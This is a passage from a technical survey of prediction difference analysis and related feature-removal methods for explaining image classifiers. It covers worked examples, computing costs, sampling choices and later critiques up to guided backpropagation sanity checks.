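3. Find the larger patch $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_w$ that contains the window. At the edge of the photograph, the window cannot be in the centre of the patch.
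4. Sample new contents for the window from the patch model and put them into the copy. Run the network on the copy and add $p(c \mid \mathbf{x}')$ to the running sum. Do this $S$ times.
5. Divide the sum by $S$. The result estimates $p(c \mid \mathbf{x} \setminus \mathbf{x}_w)$, the prediction with the window unknown.
6. Subtract the log odds of this estimate from the log odds of the original prediction, and add the difference to WE at every pixel of the window.
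7. Add 1 to counts at the same pixels.
8. Move the window by one pixel and return to step 2, until it has been in every position.
9. Divide WE by counts, pixel by pixel, to get the map.

Suppose the network gives the class a probability of 0.9 and a pixel belongs to only two windows. The average prediction is 0.6 when the first window is unknown and 0.95 when the second is unknown.

| | Probability | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
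|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 9 | 3.17 | |
| First window unknown | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.58 | +2.58 |
| Second window unknown | 0.95 | 19 | 4.25 | −1.08 |

The pixel's relevance is the average of +2.58 and −1.08, or 0.75 bits. Applying the Laplace correction, with 1.3 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, still gives 0.75 bits. The correction has a larger effect on predictions near certainty, because it limits the log odds to about 10.3 bits.

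The algorithm averages probabilities within a window but log odds across windows, and the order affects the result. If it averaged the probabilities 0.6 and 0.95 before taking log odds, the mean would be 0.775 and the pixel's relevance would be 1.39 bits.

Each pixel away from the edges of the photograph belongs to 100 windows, while a corner pixel belongs to one. Averaging over so many windows smooths the map but discards information. A pixel with 50 windows at +2 bits and 50 at −2 bits gets a relevance of 0, the same as a pixel whose windows had no effect.

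It also limits how precisely the map can locate anything. Suppose only one pixel matters, so that every window containing it has a weight of evidence of 1 bit and every other window has 0. That pixel gets a relevance of 1. A pixel five columns away shares half of those windows and gets 0.5, although it has no effect on the network. The relevance of one pixel spreads over 19 by 19 pixels. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) criticises the maps for being dispersed inside objects and leaking out of them. Some leakage is unavoidable with windows of this size, but relevance outside an object can also be correct if the network uses the background.

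### Evidence for and against a class

The sign of a pixel's relevance shows whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class, while the sign of a gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. The single pixel with brightness $x$ and score $1 - x$ illustrates the difference, again with all levels of brightness equally likely.

| Pixel | Score | Gradient | Score minus average score |
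|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| White | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The gradient is −1 in both cases, although the black pixel supports the class and the white one counts against it. Simonyan and colleagues left the sign out of their maps, and Zintgraf and colleagues did the same in the gradient maps they drew for comparison.

In the 2016 paper, GoogLeNet's map for a tabby cat is bright red on the ear and blue over large parts of the face. Zintgraf and colleagues infer that the ear is distinctive, while the face may look more like that of another kind of cat. In a photograph of a penguin, the head is evidence for the class in VGG-16 and against it in AlexNet. An unsigned gradient map could not show this difference, because the head might be equally bright for both networks.

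The total red minus the total blue in a map has no particular meaning, although viewers may be tempted to add up the colours. Prediction differences do not satisfy completeness, so the relevances need not sum to the log odds of the class. In the workshop version, Zintgraf and colleagues discuss a photograph of a golf ball that AlexNet classified with very high certainty, although large parts of the map were blue. They suggest that two intense red dots on the ball, perhaps its surface structure, outweighed the evidence for "rugby ball". This may be right, but adding up the relevances would not confirm it.

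### Half a million runs for one photograph

A window of 10 by 10 pixels fits into a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in 215 × 215 positions. With ten samples for each, a map takes

$$S(n - k + 1)^2 = 10 \times 215 \times 215 = 462{,}250$$

forward passes of the network. That is about 740 times as many as the 625 runs of an occlusion map, though far fewer than sampling a Shapley value for every pixel would take.

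The researchers used 20 samples per window in 2016 and 10 in 2017. Zhou and Kainz later measured how long the networks took to process 160 images at a time on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor for data centres. The last column of the table is based on their measurements and covers only running the network.

| Network | 2016 paper, 20 samples | 2017 paper, 10 samples | Zhou and Kainz's timings, 10 samples |
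|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| GoogLeNet | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| VGG-16 | 5 hours | 70 minutes | 172 minutes |

The figures for AlexNet and GoogLeNet agree well. Zhou and Kainz counted one window for every pixel, or 501,760 runs, but this explains only a small part of the gap for VGG-16. Drawing the random samples took them about five minutes more. They considered 172 minutes per photograph too long to be practical.

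Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Zintgraf and colleagues used ten because they saw no significant difference with more, but they gave no figures. As a rough example, suppose the predictions for a window scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of ten then has a standard error of about 0.06, so a weight of evidence of 2.58 bits could easily come out as 2.2 or 3.0. Most of this error cancels when the algorithm averages over windows, because a typical pixel's relevance is based on 1,000 samples in total.

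Two adjacent pixels share 90 of their 100 windows, and therefore most of their remaining error, so sampling noise appears as smooth patches about the size of a window. These patches are easy to mistake for objects, unlike the isolated specks of noise in a gradient map.

Zhou and Kainz found a likely case of this in a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit. The published method gave the highest relevance to a large area of the wall. When they set each window to the conditional mean $\mu_{1|2}$ and ran the network once per window, the wall no longer stood out. When they replaced the exact mean with the average of ten random samples, the wall became important again, which suggests that the sampling was the cause. The maps of the other four photographs barely changed between the exact and the sampled mean, so the test does not show how common the problem is.

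### Maps of photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the sampling method, the window size and the choice of output on ImageNet photographs, and judged the results by eye.

Zintgraf et al. tested conditional sampling against marginal sampling, which fills the window with the same region of other photographs. For photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, both of which GoogLeNet classified correctly, conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated around the object. Marginal sampling gave high relevance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, especially in the saxophone photograph.

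Marginal sampling creates edges at the border of the window, much as a grey square does, because a piece of another photograph usually doesn't match its new surroundings. Conditional sampling avoids most of these edges.

But conditional sampling also changes the meaning of relevance. As Zintgraf and colleagues point out, a pixel is now relevant only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it. Suppose a network recognises a fire engine by its large red panels. A patch in the middle of a panel is surrounded by red, so the samples that replace it are red too, the prediction stays the same, and the panel gets a relevance near zero. The edges of an object are harder to predict than its interior or a plain background, so conditional maps will tend to follow outlines whatever the network does, and a tighter fit to the object does not necessarily make a map more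 faithful.

Zintgraf and colleagues expected better models of images to improve the results by giving even less weight to predictable pixels. But a perfect model could reconstruct a dog's left eye from the rest of its face, and the eye would then get almost no relevance even if the network relied on it. Its low score would correctly reflect how little the eye adds to the rest of the photograph, but would mislead someone who wanted to know which pixels the network used.

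The size of the window also changes the map. The researchers varied the window size $k$ for a photograph of an elephant, using AlexNet and a fixed border of two pixels. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs were hard to interpret with such small windows. Larger windows gave smoother maps that were easier to read, and very large ones gave blurred maps. The researchers chose $k = 10$ as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They also note that the maps for large windows are not simply averages of those for small ones. One would expect this of a nonlinear network, since hiding a whole eye can have an effect that hiding its pixels one by one does not.

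The 2016 paper marks the 5% of pixels with the largest relevance, positive or negative, in single-pixel prediction difference maps and in gradient maps. These pixels were concentrated on the object's outline in the prediction difference maps and on the object itself in the gradient maps. The paper presents the clear outlines as an advantage of small windows. But neighbouring pixels predict each other worst at outlines, so the result may come as much from the sampler as from AlexNet.

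The 2017 paper compares the method with gradient maps on 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, including some that the network misclassified, such as a scuba diver classified as a teapot. Random selection is better than the usual practice of showing a few good examples. However, the comparison is only visual, and Zintgraf and colleagues did not measure whether either kind of map reflected what the network used. They selected the photographs in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and describe them as "quite representative".

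### Class scores, probabilities and different networks

A class score is not a probability and has no odds, so to map scores the researchers took the original score and subtracted the average score with the window unknown.

Maps of the score and maps of the probability differed most clearly in photographs of elephants. ImageNet has separate classes for "tusker", "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", and AlexNet gave them its three highest scores. The three score maps looked alike because the same features are evidence for all three classes. The three probability maps were quite different, and the ears stood out as the feature that separated the most likely class from the other two.

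For example, suppose a network has only two classes, African elephant and Indian elephant. The trunk adds 3 to both scores, while the ears add 2 to only the African elephant's score.

| | African score | Indian score | Probability of "African" | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 5 | 3 | 0.88 | |
| Trunk unknown | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Ears unknown | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.9 |

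In a map of the score, the trunk has a relevance of 3 and the ears have 2, but in a map of the probability, the trunk disappears. The score map is more useful for explaining why the network detected an elephant, and the probability map for explaining why it classified the elephant as African.

Zintgraf and colleagues also compared the three networks on the same photographs. For a hot-air balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the surrounding sky, and they thought this might be because it has the simplest architecture. For VGG-16, the balloon's basket was by far the most relevant part. The network's second-highest prediction was "parachute", so they presumed it had learned to use the square basket to tell a balloon from a parachute.

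The explanation for the basket is plausible and easy to test. Someone could paint out the basket and check whether the probability of "parachute" rises, or put a basket under a parachute. Fong and Vedaldi checked their spoon in this way, but Zintgraf and colleagues report no such test. The sky is harder to interpret, because the Gaussian adds texture to smooth areas. AlexNet may use the sky to recognise balloons, or it may react more strongly than the other networks to a patch of grain on a blue background.

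### Hidden units

The third change was to apply the analysis inside the network. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the values of one layer and $z(\mathbf{h})$ the value of a unit in a later layer. The expected value of $z$ when $h_i$ is unknown is

$$g(z \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{h_i} p(h_i \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i})\; z(\mathbf{h}_{\setminus i}, h_i)$$

A hidden unit's value is not a probability, so the weight of evidence does not apply. The activation difference takes its place:

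$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z \mid \mathbf{h}) = z(\mathbf{h}) - g(z \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i})$$

For example, take a unit with the filter (−1, 1) and a ReLU, over two pixels with the values 10 and 80. Its activation is 70. If the right pixel were unknown and equally likely to be 10 or 80, the activation would be 0 or 70, averaging 35, so the activation difference is +35. The same calculation gives +35 for the left pixel. Both pixels helped to activate the unit, the right one by being bright and the left one by being dark, but their gradients are +1 and −1 respectively.

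The formula can in principle measure the influence of any layer on any later one, but in the experiments the earlier layer was always the input photograph. Measuring one hidden layer's influence on another would require a model of how hidden values vary together, and the Gaussian describes only pixels.

Zintgraf and colleagues computed a map for every unit in a feature map of GoogLeNet, then averaged these maps to show what the whole feature map responded to. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the first convolutional layer responded to simple patterns such as edges. In a middle layer, some feature maps responded to parts of the cat's face. In the last convolutional layer, only a few feature maps were active, which the researchers took as a sign that the layer's units are highly specialised.

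They then looked at individual feature maps from the middle layer across several photographs. One map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. Zeiler and Fergus had found similar features with their deconvnet. The activation difference needs no switches, so it independently supports their findings.

A person still assigns the labels "eyes" and "background" after looking at a few photographs. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average over a feature map. If a window raises the activation of one unit by 5 and lowers that of its neighbour by 5, the average is zero.

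### Brain scans of HIV patients

The 2017 paper ends with the classifier of brain scans. The scans came from 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. They measured fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic damage in brain tissue and should on average be lower in patients. Each scan had 91 × 109 × 91 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

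A classifier might learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease if patients and controls had been scanned on different machines. Zintgraf and colleagues write that both groups were evenly distributed over the two scanners, but the numbers they give for the scanners, 121 and 39, total 160 people rather than 170.

The classifier was a logistic regression, not a deep network, trained on 12 slices of each scan from the 70 controls and the first 70 patients. In tenfold cross-validation, which tests each scan on a model trained without it, the accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

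Zintgraf and colleagues made the maps using windows of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels inside patches of 7 × 7 × 7. Analysing one scan took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. Preprocessing had aligned the brains, so a given position was roughly the same anatomical location in everyone. This contradicts the assumption that the dependence between neighbouring voxels is the same everywhere, so they also tried a sampler that accounted for location, using a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. They found its maps slightly easier to interpret.

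"Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions: Prediction Difference Analysis" compares its map for one patient with a plot of the classifier's weights, which are more scattered than the map. It also shows maps for four patients and four healthy people, all correctly classified. The patterns differ visibly between the two groups and also vary between individuals.

The comparison with the weights is less impressive than it looks, because the two are closely related. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the voxels. If a window has only a small effect on the prediction, its weight of evidence is therefore approximately

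$$\mathrm{WE}_w \approx \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_{i \in w} w_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{border}]\bigr)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of voxel $i$. Each voxel contributes its weight times the difference between its actual value and the value that its surroundings predict. This difference is what makes the map specific to the patient. Much of the smoothness, however, comes from adding up the 27 voxels of a window and averaging over the windows that overlap. Zintgraf and colleagues did not include a plot of smoothed weights, which would also have looked less scattered.

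The formula also shows a problem with conditional sampling in this application. Suppose the log odds of HIV rise by 2 bits when a voxel's value falls by 1, healthy people average 0.5 at this voxel, and a patient has 0.3. Compared with a healthy person, the low value adds 0.4 bits of evidence for HIV. But if the damage is widespread, the surrounding voxels are low as well, and the value expected from them might be 0.32. The voxel then contributes only 0.04 bits. Damage spread over a large region could therefore be nearly invisible in the map even if the classifier had based its decision on it, while damage confined to a few voxels would stand out.

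Zintgraf and colleagues assumed that the better a classifier is, the closer its explanations come to the true difference between the classes. Suppressor variables are an exception, because even the best model can rely on them. The team presented the results as a demonstration, stating "we claim no medical validity", and said that a thorough analysis with medical experts was outside the scope of the paper. For clinical use, they called for a better classifier and an interactive three-dimensional display. They considered the computing time acceptable because patients who are not in acute danger often wait much longer than half an hour for a test result.

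## Since 2018: the weaknesses of prediction differences and attempts to repair them

Prediction difference analysis removes one window at a time, so saturation affects it as it did the 2008 method. Gu and Tresp (2019) checked whether this happens in real networks in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*. They took a photograph of two zebras, made three copies with a different piece missing from each, and recorded the probability that five networks assigned to "zebra".

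| Network | Original | Head missing | Part of body missing | Another part missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | .9999 | .9999 | .9999 | .9999 |
| VGG-16 | .9999 | .9995 | .9999 | .9997 |
| Inception-v3 | .9999 | .9999 | .9999 | .9999 |
| ResNet | .9985 | .9987 | .9975 | .9987 |
| DenseNet | .9805 | .9711 | .9900 | .9873 |

The largest drop in probability was 0.0094, and several probabilities rose. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion. The remaining stripes are enough for the network to assign the label, so each missing piece gets a relevance near zero.

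The test is slightly unfair to the published method, because Gu and Tresp subtract probabilities and Zintgraf and colleagues subtracted log odds. For VGG-16, the fall in probability from .9999 to .9995 cuts the odds from about 10,000 to 2,000, a weight of evidence of 2.3 bits. The Laplace correction reduces this to 0.55 bits, but the head would still be visible in the map. For AlexNet and Inception-v3, however, the probabilities are unchanged to four decimal places. When Gu and Tresp repeated the test on the class scores, before the softmax, some networks were still saturated, including Inception-v3 and ResNet.

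Saturation can come from the softmax, which flattens out near 1, or from the score itself. *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) deals with the first kind by calibration, dividing all the class scores by one constant chosen so that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. With two classes and a constant of 3, probabilities of .9999 and .9995 become .956 and .926, and the difference grows from 0.0004 to 0.029. Calibration does not help with the second kind, because a score that stays the same when the head disappears will also stay the same after it is divided by 3.

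### Scoring a patch on its own

Gu and Tresp's remedy is to keep one feature and remove all the others. If $f(x_i)$ is the prediction from feature $i$ alone, the rest of the input has the relevance

$$R_{\setminus i} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(x_i)$$

The method divides this equally among the other $n - 1$ features, and each feature adds up the shares it receives:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{R_{\setminus j}}{n - 1}$$

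Their example is a classifier that outputs $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, with the input (1, 1, 0). Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so all three prediction differences are 0. The contextual version keeps one feature at a time. The output is 1 with $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone and 0 with $x_3$ alone, so the relevance of the other two features is 0, 0 and 1 respectively. Feature $x_1$ receives half of the 0 from $x_2$ and half of the 1 from $x_3$, or 0.5. By the same calculation, $x_2$ gets 0.5 and $x_3$ gets 0.

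Rearranging the formula shows that $r_i$ equals $f(x_i)/(n-1)$ plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The map therefore ranks patches by what the network predicts from each patch alone.

That creates the opposite weakness. Suppose the output is 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and $x_3$ has no effect. For the input (1, 1, 0), with missing features set to 0, no feature alone produces an output of 1. The contextual method therefore gives all three a relevance of 1, including the irrelevant $x_3$, whereas removing one feature at a time correctly gives 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary prediction difference measures what a feature adds when all the others are known, while the contextual version in effect ranks features by what each adds when none of the others are known. The Shapley value also includes the cases where only some of the others are known.

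For photographs, the method cuts out a window of 20 by 20 pixels, enlarges it to the network's full input size and classifies it. The window moves five pixels at a time and the method needs no random samples, so a map takes about 1,700 runs. On VGG-16, the average time fell from 86.62 minutes to 42.68 seconds, while LIME took 5.17 minutes. The speedup was similar for the other four networks, at nearly 120 times on the same graphics processor.

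The method requires the network to classify an enlarged patch, but a scrap of fur at eleven times its normal size is not a typical training image. Gu and Tresp say the method works best with networks that tolerate changes of scale and position, and they call it unsuitable for networks trained on centred handwritten digits. It also handles evidence against a class poorly. The class probability for a patch cannot fall below zero, so patches that count against the class receive much the same relevance as empty ones.

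In a test on 1,000 photographs, Gu and Tresp covered a 9-by-9-pixel square at the peak of each map. The log odds of the class fell further with the contextual maps than with LIME or the original method. This is reasonable evidence that the peaks are in better places, but the test provides little evidence about the rest of the map.

### What "unknown" should mean

Saturation comes from removing features one at a time. Choosing replacement values is a separate difficulty, because marginal samples can create impossible inputs and conditional samples can hide the effect of a feature that its neighbours predict.

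An extreme case shows the conflict. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with a 50% chance that both are 0 and a 50% chance that both are 1, and the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removing one feature, conditional sampling | 0 | 0 |
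| Shapley value, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional sampling recovers the value of $x_1$ from $x_2$, so the prediction stays at 1 and the relevance of $x_1$ is 0. The relevance of $x_2$ is also 0 because the model never uses it. The map is therefore blank, although the output depends entirely on $x_1$. Marginal sampling correctly attributes the output to $x_1$, but only by running the model on (0, 1), an input that cannot occur. This is harmless with a model this simple, but a trained network could return almost anything on such an input.

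Blücher and colleagues regard the zeros as an advantage of conditional prediction differences, because any relevance that remains must come from the model and cannot be inflated by correlation. That is a fair defence of the nonzero values, but it does not help someone looking at a blank map. Removing both features together recovers the 0.5, but the user has to think of trying it.

Most of the dispute has been about Shapley values. Researchers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Chen and colleagues gave the two sides their slogans, "true to the model" and "true to the data".

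The argument for marginal sampling is that conditional Shapley values violate the dummy axiom, since $x_2$ gets 0.25 although it has no effect on the model. Someone who wants to change the model's output would waste effort on $x_2$. Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate, and estimation errors can carry over into the explanation.

Defenders of conditional sampling argue that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not count. Sarpong and Commey call such outputs extrapolation. They also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so that the explanations hide the discrimination. Covert and colleagues also argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the axioms of probability. In the example, a person who knows only that $x_2$ is 1 should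 predict an output of 1. Marginal sampling predicts 0.5, which is the wrong expectation for anyone who knows how the data are distributed.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They think the conditional version can help detect bias, because it can give relevance to a sensitive feature that the designers left out but the model reconstructs from others. They also found that a scientist can learn about the data by changing the model instead of the explanation method. In their simulated drug-response test, they replaced the sparse linear model with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, and the marginal version then spread its relevance over those genes too.

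For tables, this seems to settle most practical cases. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal Shapley values as the default for models built from decision trees, with conditional values as a supplement where the correlation is structural. Photographs are harder, because marginal samples leave visible seams and conditional samples may restore what they were supposed to remove. Even for tables, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and compares both versions on four prediction tasks from US census data.

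### Faster removal

Zhou and Kainz made the original algorithm about ten times faster by filling each window once with its conditional mean. They justify the shortcut by tracing averages through the network. In a linear layer, the average output equals the output for the average input, but in a ReLU it may not. For example, if a ReLU's input averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0.40, while the output for the average input is 0. The error almost vanishes when the input's mean is several standard deviations from zero.

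To see whether real networks meet this condition, they sampled a window 160 times and recorded the inputs to the ReLUs in the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Most units varied very little, but the window was in the top left corner of the photograph, where it would probably have little effect on those layers anyway. In a better test on 200 photographs, they compared AlexNet's output for the mean filling with its average output over 500 samples. The error was very close to zero for more than half of the photographs, and larger errors were increasingly rare. They used one fixed window position here too, so it is unclear how well the shortcut works on the parts of an object that matter most.

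*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* uses superpixels instead of square windows. It divides the photograph into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels, replaces each one once, and averages the five resulting maps. This takes 62 runs, or about five seconds with GoogLeNet. It fills each region with the dominant colour at the photograph's edges, plus slight random variation, on the assumption that the edges are mostly background.

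In a photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. Large regions help with saturation, because erasing a superpixel that covers a whole dog removes the eyes, nose and fur together. They would not help with two separate zebras unless both fell into the same region. The crisp outlines in these maps come from the segmentation and give no information about the network. The method also sets negative differences to zero, which discards evidence against a class. Zintgraf and colleagues had considered showing such evidence a strength.

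### Filling the gap with a generative model

By 2018, neural networks could complete photographs with large missing parts far more convincingly than a Gaussian could. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used such a network to fill the gaps and combined it with a search for the region that matters. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel its own probability of dropping out, starting at 0.5, and repeats these steps:

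1. Draw a batch of random masks from the current probabilities.
2. Fill the missing pixels of each copy with the generative model, using the pixels that remain.
3. Run the classifier and compute the log odds of the class.
4. Adjust the dropout probabilities to keep the log odds high while keeping as few original pixels as possible.

The final probabilities form the map, which takes about a minute to compute on one graphics processor. Because a mask can remove many separate patches at once, the search can detect combinations of patches that a sliding window misses.

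This is the preservation version of the learned masks described earlier. Chang and colleagues also tried deletion, but it produced more artefacts. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes is enough.

They compared six fillings using ResNet and 50,000 photographs. The table gives the localisation error and Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric. To compute the saliency metric, one draws a box around the highlighted pixels, crops the photograph to it, enlarges the crop and classifies it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower is better in both columns.

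| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual attention GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No map, fixed box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The contextual attention GAN, the strongest generative model, scored best on the saliency metric but worst at locating objects. Chang and colleagues argue that a box around the whole object is the wrong standard because their maps highlight small, informative areas, sometimes outside the object. In one photograph of a fish, for example, the map marked part of the net around the fish. This is a good reason to distrust the localisation scores. But every other filling method scored worse than the fixed box on the saliency metric, so better filling alone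 does not guarantee a useful map.

Chang and colleagues also measured how well each filling repaired random holes in 1,000 photographs. ResNet's probability for the correct class stayed highest when the two neural networks filled the holes, and Chang and colleagues count this as a sign of quality. It is also a reason for caution, because a model that restores what the mask removed brings back the problem of the two equal features. The search reduces this problem by making large holes, which leave the model less to reconstruct from.

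Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), put a similar model into three existing methods, including occlusion and LIME. It made LIME's maps more robust for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, the kinds of image the model fills well. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fillings constrain explanations too strongly, and replaces them in FIDO with knockoffs, synthetic variables that imitate the correlations among the real ones but add no information about the label.

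All of these methods depend on a second model, which can have its own faults. Sarpong and Commey list validating that model as an open problem, because the usual measures of image quality were not designed for this purpose.

### Measuring interactions

Blücher and colleagues kept the prediction difference and added a measure of how features act together. For two features or groups of features, $Y$ and $Z$, they compute

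$$J_{YZ} = f - m_Y - m_Z + m_{YZ}$$

where $f$ is the actual prediction and each $m$ is the average prediction with the features in its subscript unknown. If the two groups act independently in an additive model, $J_{YZ}$ is zero.

They apply this to "1 OR 1", the example Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used against removing one feature at a time. The prediction is 1, and it stays at 1 when only one feature is unknown. When both are unknown, it averages 3/4 if all inputs are equally likely. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. The effect of each feature when the other is also unknown is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The two effects and the interaction add up to the total change, 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. The negative interaction means the two features' effects overlap.

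*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes the relation to Shapley values in similar terms. Removing one feature measures its full effect, including all of every interaction it takes part in. In this example, the result is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The Shapley value includes only a share of the interaction, so each feature gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Blücher and colleagues show that OR, AND and exclusive OR have the same pattern of interactions up to a constant factor, so the pattern does not reveal which logic produced it. For classifiers, they argue for the information difference over the weight of evidence because, with suitable sampling, only the information difference gives zero interaction for features that are independent within each class.

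To test the method on a known answer, the researchers trained a random forest on 3,600 examples of a function of four independent features. One term multiplied the absolute value of one feature by the sign of another. In a plot of single-feature relevances, one of this pair split into two branches, a sign that something else was affecting it. The interaction measure identified the other feature and recovered the form of the term. This is better evidence than a plausible picture, but the features were independent and the researchers knew the exact distribution to sample from, neither of which is true of real data.

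The computation grows in proportion to the number of features or pairs that the user asks about. For handwritten digits, Blücher and colleagues used about 50 superpixels with 600 fillings each, so the single relevances took about 30,000 runs. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, so they measured only the pairs that included the most relevant superpixel. They argue that their results are also more reliable than Shapley values, because filling one region leaves most of the image real, while Shapley values require inputs that are almost entirely artificial. This advantage shrinks when saturation forces the user to remove larger groups of features.

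### Three choices behind every removal method

By 2020 there were so many ways of removing features that it was hard to tell which differences between them mattered. Covert and colleagues reduced these differences to three choices: how a method removes features, which output it explains, and how it summarises the effects. The table applies their scheme to some of the methods described here.

| Method | Removal | Output explained | Summary |
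|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| Prediction difference analysis | Conditional average | Prediction | Remove one feature |
| Contextual version | Enlarge the remaining patch | Prediction | Keep one feature |
| LIME for photographs | Fixed value | Prediction | Fit a linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal average | Prediction | Shapley value |
| FIDO | Generative model | Prediction | Find a small sufficient region |
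| Permutation test | Marginal values | Error over a data set | Remove one feature |

The permutation test shuffles one column of a table and measures how much the model's error rises, so it describes the model's overall performance rather than a single decision.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter account of the scheme, points out that the removal step is interchangeable between methods. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices. The scheme also helps in deciding what to repair. Saturation belongs to the last column, so a better generative model will not fix it if the method still removes one small patch at a time. Strange inputs belong to the removal column, so computing Shapley values with grey squares still produces them.

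### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using additive attributions should report. They offer the list to authors and reviewers as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Although prediction differences need not add up to the output, the items suit them well. For the 2017 maps of photographs, the entries might read:

| Item | Entry for prediction difference analysis |
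|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG-16; class probability or score |
| 2. Features and display | Windows of 10 × 10 pixels, averaged where they overlap; signed colours |
| 3. Baseline or reference distribution | Gaussian model of ImageNet patches |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | Sampled given a border two pixels wide |
| 5. Path or sampling design | One window removed at a time, in every position |
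| 6. Axioms satisfied or not | Completeness does not hold |
| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | Ten samples per window; no error estimate |
| 8. Sanity checks | None |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability measure | None; visual comparison only |
| 10. Known failure modes | Saturation; features that their surroundings predict |

Most of these entries take one line and no extra work, but filling the gaps at items 8 and 9 requires experiments. For item 8, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one of two checks: whether the map changes when the network's weights are replaced with random ones, or whether it changes when the network is trained on shuffled labels.

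## 2016 to 2026: does the map depend on the network?

It is hard to prove a map wrong because nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. But researchers can test whether a map changes when the network does. A map that stays the same cannot explain that network. Guided backpropagation, which produces some of the sharpest maps, did worst on such tests from 2016 on.

### The same picture for every class

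A deconvnet picture depends on the unit being explained and on what the method records as the photograph passes forward through the network. The method records the pooling switches and, in guided backpropagation, which ReLUs were active. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the unit or the records matter more. They kept the records from one photograph and changed only the unit, first from the most active one to another chosen at random, then to a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, particularly for AlexNet's last layers.

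The records contain much of the information in the image, even though they show only where the filters responded, not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output. Giving it both the switches and the ReLU records cut the error by 15% compared with the switches alone, and by 46% compared with the ReLU records alone.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained mathematically why this happens. They started with a network of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. For a patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation computes

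$$\sum_i \max(0, V_i)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i^{\top} y > 0\,]$$

where $w_i$ is a filter, $V_i$ is the signal that reaches it from the class score, and the last factor is 1 if the patch activates the filter and 0 otherwise. A patch activates the filters that resemble it, and the average of many random filters that resemble a patch looks like the patch. Since the method drops negative signals, nothing cancels this average out.

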